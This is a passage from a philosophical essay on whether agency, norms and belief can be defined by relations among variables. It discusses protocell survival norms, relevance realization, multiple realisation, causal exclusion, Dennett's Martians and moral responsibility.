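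A relation among variables can describe whether a thermostat keeps a room between 18 and 21 degrees, but the observer decides that this range counts as success. The same mathematics would apply to any other range. The success signal in a teleo-environment also comes from the observer. Barandiaran and Egbert call such norms "derived". They note that an object can be broken for one purpose and work perfectly for another, and that nothing inside the object determines which purpose counts. This account is acceptable for coffee machines, but it implies that whether an animal has failed depends on the observer.

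Appealing to selection history avoids this by referring to earlier values of variables. But it still requires a reason why what selection favoured in the past ought to happen now. Barandiaran and Egbert also think it reverses the order of explanation. In their view, selection favoured a trait because the trait already served a norm in a living system.

### Norms from survival

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look for a norm that belongs to the system. They require an agent to be an individual that maintains its own distinctness, to be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and to regulate that interaction by a norm of its own. Their examples show how the conditions come apart:

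| Case | Individual | Active source | Meets its own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They doubt that correlations alone can identify the active source. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls follow nearly the same path, and gravity dominates both. The diver differs in making a brief sequence of muscle movements that changes the conditions under which body and surroundings interact.

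The norm comes from the way living things persist. A stone lasts if nothing destroys it, but a cell lasts only by continually rebuilding itself, so some of the things it might do would keep it in existence and others would not. Barandiaran and Egbert turned this idea into a model of a protocell, a very simple cell-like system. It contains chemicals A that convert food F into more A, and A also breaks down. With their reaction rates, the concentration of A changes at the rate

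dA/dt = 0.5 × F × A² − 0.075 × A³ − A

The positive term is growth, and the other two are the reverse reaction and decay. With the food level constant at 1.4, A settles at 7.57 if it starts above 1.76 and falls to zero if it starts below. If the food level stays below about 1.1, A always falls to zero.

A protocell with A at 3 in food at 1.0 is alive but shrinking, and will die unless its surroundings change. Barandiaran and Egbert call the region of such states "precarious". A food level above about 1.12 would save the protocell, but once A has fallen to 1, it will need more than 2.15. Because food can enter only at a limited rate, there is also a "terminal" region, where the protocell is still alive but nothing can save it. Barandiaran and Egbert define the normative field at each precarious point as the smallest steady rise in food that would save the protocell in time. Behaviour follows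 the norm if its effect on food correlates positively with this field, as it generally does when the protocell swims towards food.

This goes well beyond a good set, because the thresholds follow from the reaction rates and nobody stipulated them. They also allow failure in degrees, since a protocell can do too little, or act too late, and still recover. But nothing in the equation makes survival the goal, since zero is as stable a resting point as 7.57. A light switch also has two stable positions, and that doesn't mean it ought to be in one rather than the other.

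The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and his co-authors follow, held that existence is an organism's own goal because the organism exists only by doing something. The protocell exists, and things can go well or badly for it, only while A is above zero. That is a good reason to treat the living state differently, but the norm it yields is conditional: if this protocell is to go on existing, it must find food. Relations among variables are enough to establish that conditional. A reductionist can say that biological norms are only conditionals of this kind, and the equation contains no unconditional "ought".

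*A Matter of Time* criticizes the survival account for being too permissive, since flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves for a while, and examines whether a system regenerates the constraints that keep it going. For Abel and colleagues, who took their marks of agency largely from Barandiaran and his co-authors, survival would be just one of the principles an observer can use to pick out meaningful goals. This seems to overlook that the protocell's thresholds don't depend on anyone's principle, although the decision to call them norms might.

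Like Kripke, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo draw on Wittgenstein, but they reach a different conclusion. They argue that attributing norms to creatures without a social life is deeply paradoxical, and that dispositions often explain living processes better. On this view, a bacterium that swims to its death is showing a disposition that is sometimes fatal, not making a mistake. A biologist who describes it this way can still make all the same predictions, which suggests that the norm in the protocell model is a useful summary of the dynamics and not an extra cause.

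Survival also accounts for too few norms. A salmon that dies after spawning has not failed at what it was doing, and the child's miscount does her no harm. Barandiaran and his co-authors allow for norms that belong to self-sustaining psychological or cultural forms of life and so serve survival only indirectly or not at all, but the protocell model does not account for the norms of counting. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, maintains that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. In the 2013 model, however, the protocell's goal is one of the equilibria, and the law for A determines where it lies.

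### The claim that agency cannot be formalised

All these proposals assume that one can list the relevant variables and their possible values. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, deny this. They borrow Savage's contrast between a small world, where the possible states and actions are settled in advance, and a large world, where they are not. They argue that algorithms work in small worlds, while organisms live in a large one. What matters about water, for example, depends on the organism and on what it is doing. A paramecium has to drill through it as if it were syrup, while a porpoise glides.

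Their negative argument has four steps:

1. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to single out what is relevant to it.
2. Nobody can list everything that might be relevant. There may be endless ways to divide up a situation, and relevant features have no property in common that would define them as a class.
3. Searching for the right list is another problem, with its own possibly relevant features, and so on without end.
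4. Even bacteria manage to respond to what is relevant, so they cannot be doing it by following an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues also propose that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it continually reshape one another. They conclude that nobody can state the future possibilities of evolution as a probability distribution, because organisms create new possibilities as they act. If they are right, a stochastic process is the wrong kind of object for describing life, because its set of possible values must be specified in advance. They compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unproved. They accept that simulations can approximate what organisms do, but deny that any simulation could capture all of it.

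The regress in the third step is less serious than it looks. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium's responses as habits that evolved by trial and error over many generations. The search for relevance therefore stops at an inherited mechanism, and a formal model can start there too. Barandiaran and Egbert simulate such a mechanism with a short rule: the bacterium keeps swimming while food is increasing, and otherwise tends to turn in a random direction.

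A set can be definite even if we cannot list its members. Like the features of Lewis's picture made of dots, the ways of grouping a system's states are too many to write down, but they are all fixed once the states are. If every opportunity an organism meets is a way of grouping physical states, a new opportunity is a grouping that nobody had needed before. Jaeger and colleagues would question whether any such grouping captures what something means to an organism, but that objection is about content rather than the size of the list.

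Probability theory can also handle kinds of event that nobody has named. In the Chinese restaurant process, observations are customers and kinds are tables, and each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. After n observations, the next belongs to a new kind with probability a/(n + a), where a is a fixed number. If a is 1, the tenth observation has a 10% chance of being something new. The model doesn't predict what the new thing will be or what anyone could do with it, which is what interests Jaeger and colleagues most.

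*A Matter of Time* continues their line of thought with a formal account. It describes a self-producing organisation as a network of variables whose joint distribution depends on context, material and past interactions. It also separates agency, which requires anticipation, from open-endedness, in which a system can also rebuild its own variables, its ways of measuring and acting, and the norms that define its future survival. Under this distinction, something with a fixed set of variables could be an agent, so agency might be formalisable even if open-ended evolution is not.

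A distribution that changes with history can also be part of a larger distribution that doesn't change. If a controller raises its target temperature by a degree after every cold week, its norm changes, but a model can include the target as a variable and give the probability of each new value. In general, if a rule gives the probability of every change in a system's variables and norms, based on everything that has happened so far, then that rule and the starting probabilities determine a single distribution over all possible histories. To show that no stochastic process can describe agency, Jaeger and colleagues would need to show that no such rule exists, but their argument shows at most that no limited being could write one down.

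## What science would gain and lose

Even if a definition in terms of variables picked out exactly the systems that have beliefs, scientists would still want to know whether those systems have enough in common to study together. Philosophers discuss this question under the name of multiple realisation, the idea that different physical structures can support the same mental state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees.

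### One mental state in many materials

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argues from multiple realisation that psychology probably doesn't reduce to physics. His first example is Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signed cheque. A physical description that covered every payment would be a long list of unlike events joined by "or", and Fodor doubts that such a list appears in any law of physics. A bridge law linking payments to physics would also have to cover every kind of money that people could ever use. Fodor expects the same of psychology, where each thought may be a physical event even if no physical kind matches the psychological kind "thought about rain".

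Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts that mental states have many physical bases but argues that this threatens psychology's standing as a single science. He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If millions of observed samples of jade were green but all of them were jadeite, they would be no evidence that nephrite is green. "Jade is green" is therefore two claims, and the samples would support only one. Similarly, if the physical bases of pain are too varied to appear together in a law, then pain can't appear in one either, because pain occurs exactly when one of those bases does. Evidence that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans would be no reason to expect the same of Martians with a different kind of brain. Psychology would then break up into a science of human minds, a science of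 reptile minds and so on.

Researchers also disagree about how common multiple realisation is. Supporters cite an experiment in which ferrets could still see after their optic nerves were redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much less well than other ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, which questions the evidence for multiple realisation, quotes Fodor as still thinking in 1997 that it refutes reduction "once and for all".

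### A reduction to structure

Fodor objected to bridge laws that mention physical kinds. A bridge law that mentions only probabilities avoids his objection, because a stochastic process leaves open what its variables are made of. But such a law reduces agency to structure, not physics. It doesn't imply that minds are physical, since a ghost whose states changed with the right probabilities would also count as an agent.

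Kim's objection is harder to avoid. Some generalisations follow from a definition of belief, so they apply to anything that meets it. If a machine satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition, its beliefs change by Bayes' rule whether it is made of silicon or nerve cells, and nobody has to test each material separately. But no such definition implies that random pains cause anxiety, so psychologists would have to test that on Martians. They could use Lewis's method to include the link to anxiety in the definition of pain. However, Kim points out that if a whole psychological theory defines mental states, humans and Martians could share one only if the whole theory were true of both. Adding to a definition therefore allows more to be derived from it but reduces the number of systems it covers.

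Science would also still need physical descriptions. In the heated room, heating succeeds with probability 0.9, but only the physics of heaters and walls can explain why, or predict the new probability after someone opens a window. Physics is also necessary when a system stops working as its model assumes. Dennett notes that anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from how its owner set it, but not after someone has pumped it full of liquid helium.

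### Whether beliefs have any causal work left

If a belief can have many physical bases, it may seem that the physical base does everything and the belief does nothing. Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a conflict between four claims:

1. Some physical events have mental causes. Jennie eats a peach because she wants one.
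2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If physics involves chance, earlier physical events fix the probability of each later one.
3. The mental cause is distinct from the physical cause.
4. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, unless separate processes happen to converge, as when lightning strikes a house just as a lit match falls into the rubbish.

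Jennie's desire depends on the state of her brain, so the two are not separate processes. If her brain state is enough to move her arm, claim 4 implies that her desire plays no part in causing the movement.

Let N be the detailed state of a brain, M a belief that depends entirely on N, and A an action. Then P(A | N, M) = P(A | N), so knowing the belief does not help predict the action if an observer already knows the detailed state.

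Reductionists reject claim 3. If a belief is just a grouping of detailed brain states, it does not compete with them, any more than a crowd competes with its members to fill a room. But reductionists still have to explain why we should call the grouping, rather than the exact state, the cause. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies offer an explanation that people who accept claim 3 can also use. They hold that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. F makes the difference to G if, in relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present and absent whenever F is absent. Suppose a drug comes in steps of 50 mg and cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. The cause is a dose of at least 150 mg. It isn't a dose of exactly 150 mg, because 200 mg would also have worked, and it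 isn't a dose above 50 mg, because 100 mg would have failed.

List and Menzies take their main example from experiments at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded nerve cells in monkeys. From the cells' firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same rate. If a monkey's cells had fired in a slightly different sequence, it would still have intended to reach for the same target and would have done so. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the exact sequence, caused the movement.

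List and Menzies consider only causes that guarantee their effects, but the idea extends to probabilities. Suppose that ten nerve cells determine how likely Tom is to take an umbrella. Each is either firing or silent, which gives 1,024 patterns. Tom expects rain if at least four cells are firing, which is the case in 848 of the patterns. He takes an umbrella with probability 0.95 if he expects rain and 0.05 if he does not. This morning seven cells are firing.

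| Change to Tom's brain | Cells firing | Expects rain | Probability of taking an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Yes | 0.95 |
| One cell switches on or off | 8 or 6 | Yes | 0.95 |
| A different seven cells fire | 7 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Four of the seven fall silent | 3 | No | 0.05 |

Changing the exact pattern does not change Tom's action unless it also changes his belief. The equation above now has a counterpart, P(A | N, M) = P(A | M), so an observer who already knows that Tom expects rain cannot predict his action any better by learning the exact pattern. The probabilities are therefore no reason to say that the pattern causes the action and the belief does not.

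A poor grouping would not have this property. If patterns with exactly four firing cells led to an umbrella only 30% of the time, the effect of expecting rain would depend on which pattern was present. If all patterns were equally likely, Tom would take an umbrella about 79% of the times he expected rain, but an observer who counted the firing cells could predict his choice more accurately. This suggests testing any proposed belief variable by checking whether all the detailed states it groups together have the same effects. The test also partly answers Kim's comparison with jade, because it can show that physically different states belong together when explaining an action.

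### Objections to causes at a higher level

Kim replies that by a cause he means something that produces or generates its effect, which is stronger than making a difference to it. List and Menzies find this notion of production unclear. It could mean that the effect reliably follows the cause whatever the circumstances, but then a man's contraceptive pills would count as causing him not to get pregnant, even though they have nothing to do with it. Someone who wants to define agency by relations between variables has already given up any further notion of production, for nerve cells as well as for beliefs.

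Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, argues that List and Menzies's test can still pick the wrong cause. In one example, scientists train a pigeon to peck only at red objects, then draw a disk at random from a box that holds one crimson disk and one blue disk. They draw the crimson disk, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. By the test, being crimson made the difference, although the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red. Jäger proposes asking what would have happened if the disk had been red but not crimson, even though the box held no such disk.

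Jäger also objects that List and Menzies never explain how similar a situation must be to count as relevant. Jäger's rival account keeps the principle that a belief and its physical base cannot both cause the same action. In this account, the belief can be the cause, and Jäger drops the assumption that every physical effect with a cause has one at the lowest physical level. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that Kim relies on a biased view of causation. But he thinks they put too much emphasis on whether an effect would still occur if the physical base changed.

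Michael Baumgartner has argued that Woodward's conditions on interventions, read strictly, imply that nobody can ever intervene on a belief, even in an experiment. The conditions require that an intervention on a belief not affect the action by a route that bypasses the belief. But nobody can change a person's belief without changing their nerve cells, which also affect what the person does. Woodward has replied that the conditions were never meant to rule out changes in whatever a variable itself depends on. This seems right, because otherwise nobody could test the effects of temperature, which no one can change without changing the motion of molecules.

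### What the Martians miss

Robert Nozick suggested an objection to Dennett that separates what is true of people from what is useful for predicting them. In it, Martians find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing prices days ahead, without treating anyone as having beliefs. Dennett replies that they would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his voice. But they would miss that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

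Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is on his way home with his boss, and asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating things like how hard the car will brake at a junction five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

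Whether the Martians lack information depends on what their description contains. If they have worked out only what will actually happen, they don't know that other finger movements would have had the same result. A full probabilistic description, with the effects of interventions, includes that fact as an equation:

P(order placed | do(these movements)) = P(order placed | do(those movements))

The Martians could calculate both sides whenever they liked. What they lack is a reason to compare these two movements and not others.

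A good grouping helps scientists a great deal when data are limited. Suppose a researcher needs 100 observations to estimate each probability. Learning how Tom's nerve cells affect his umbrella use would take 102,400 observations if the researcher studied each of the 1,024 patterns separately. A researcher who already knew which patterns amounted to expecting rain would need only 200, 100 for each of the two groups, and could make predictions about patterns nobody had seen before.

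Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, observes that Fodor wavers over whether the independence of sciences such as psychology depends on what people can know or on how the world is. In Tom's case it depends on both. Needing fewer observations matters only to someone who has to make them, but the 848 patterns would have the same effect on his umbrella even if nobody noticed. Scientists who replaced talk of belief with the full probability table would therefore lose no facts about behaviour, but they would lose an efficient way to find and state those facts. Dennett used this kind of efficiency to define real patterns.

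Dennett adds that a Martian who competes against a human already treats the human as having beliefs and wanting to win. This shows how hard it is for intelligent beings to do without these concepts, but an indispensable concept can still be defined.

### Tests and comparisons

A definition in terms of variables would allow experiments to refute claims about agency. For example, the claim that a bacterium wants food, which may otherwise be just a figure of speech, would become a prediction that the bacterium will change its policy if swimming stops bringing it food. Such a definition would also apply to systems that have no brain, such as firms. A firm may replace its whole staff and go on setting prices by the same rule, so researchers could ask whether the firm pursues profit without asking what any employee wants.

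Putting cells, animals, firms and machines on one scale is harder. The highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure is the natural logarithm of the number of options, so a chess player who always finds the only good move among 30 scores 3.40 per move, against 0.69 for the perfect mouse. The difference reflects the number of options and may have nothing to do with how strongly each pursues its goal. Dividing each score by its maximum would make the two equal, but it would also give the chess player the same score as a thermostat.

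O'Brien doubts that a category wide enough to include bees would support many interesting generalisations. In O'Brien's examples, a bee keeps trying to fly towards nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier it can't pass. A cat stalking a pigeon does better because it retreats when it notices a dog, but it does not judge that continuing would be a mistake. A child reaching for an apple stops because it belongs to her friend and she thinks taking it would be wrong. O'Brien thinks the cat and the child may still belong to one category, with subdivisions for abilities such as recognising reasons. If so, separate measurements of memory, flexibility and planning would be more informative than a single score for agency.

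Researchers who use formal definitions must also state their assumptions. Two people who disagree about a thermostat can then check whether they listed different goals or gave the same goals different initial probabilities. But in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy warned that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding an exact test that works in every possible state of the world destroys them. Under such a test, a memory chip would lose all its interesting beliefs because of a one-in-a-billion fault.

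### The subject's point of view

None of these definitions covers what it is like to have a belief or a desire. Kim held that beliefs and desires can be defined by what they do, but, as Closer to Truth reports, he denied that felt qualities, such as the painfulness of pain, can be. If he was right, the reduction fails for sensations but may still succeed for agency.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think the failure would spread, because they hold that beliefs get their content from conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that experience is about things by its own nature. If someone seems to see a red apple on the table, their experience already represents the world as being a certain way, and it may be wrong. A brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences would represent the same thing, even if it had never been near an apple. Uriah Kriegel holds that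 all content ultimately comes from experience. On his view, an unconscious state has content only because an ideal interpreter would assign it some, and the interpreter's conscious thoughts don't get their content that way.

If Kriegel's view is correct, it would explain several things that relations between variables leave open. Thinking of a dog might feel different from thinking of a dog or a fox, whatever caused the thought. Swampman would have thoughts from his first moment. The view also challenges the suggestion that we can specify the observer as just another process, since an observer without experience would have no content to give.

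One reply is that thoughts may not differ enough in how they feel. Many philosophers doubt that believing there are seven biscuits has a feeling apart from the words or images that come with it. It is also unclear how a feeling could determine which liquid a thought about water refers to, since the two women in Putnam's story have the same experiences. Horgan and Tienson accept that this kind of reference depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

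A more basic question is whether experience itself depends on relations between variables. If it does, so does any content that comes from it, and the definitions only need extending. If it does not, the definitions leave out the source of that content and describe at most its effects. Two systems with the same transducer will respond in the same way to every input, whether or not either is conscious. A science of behaviour could therefore leave out experience, but a science of the mind could not.

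### Holding people responsible

People also use the concept of intention to blame, punish and excuse one another, and the exclusion argument threatens this practice. Nobody blames a person in chains for failing to help someone who has fallen, because a person in chains can't act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim held that if mental states caused nothing, nobody could act in the sense responsibility requires, so nobody would be responsible for anything. In *My Brain Made Me Do It* (2017), List and Menzies argue against the exclusion argument as applied to free will. On their account of causes, what Tom believed made the difference to what he did. He can't excuse himself by pointing to the exact pattern in his nerve cells, because most small changes to that pattern would have left him doing the same thing.

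Under the formal definitions, what someone intends can depend on which variables the observer includes in the model, but a prosecutor should not be able to turn an accident into a murder by adding a variable. A legal system could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which variables count, and a written model would at least let the defence see what the prosecution had assumed. Fixed rules would make verdicts consistent, but a defendant could still object that the resulting model was wrong about what he was trying to do.

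P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible involves attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that we suspend these attitudes when we regard someone as a thing to manage or treat. Describing people with a table of probabilities encourages us to regard them that way, but does not require it. Someone may know exactly which pressures led a friend to break a promise and still resent the friend for breaking it.

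Responsibility also seems to require more than intention. O'Brien's child can understand that the apple belongs to someone else and that taking it would be wrong, which is part of why we might blame her for taking it. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention doesn't require that understanding. By their definition, one of the CoinRun programs intended to get its coin, but nobody would call it a thief if the coin had belonged to another player.
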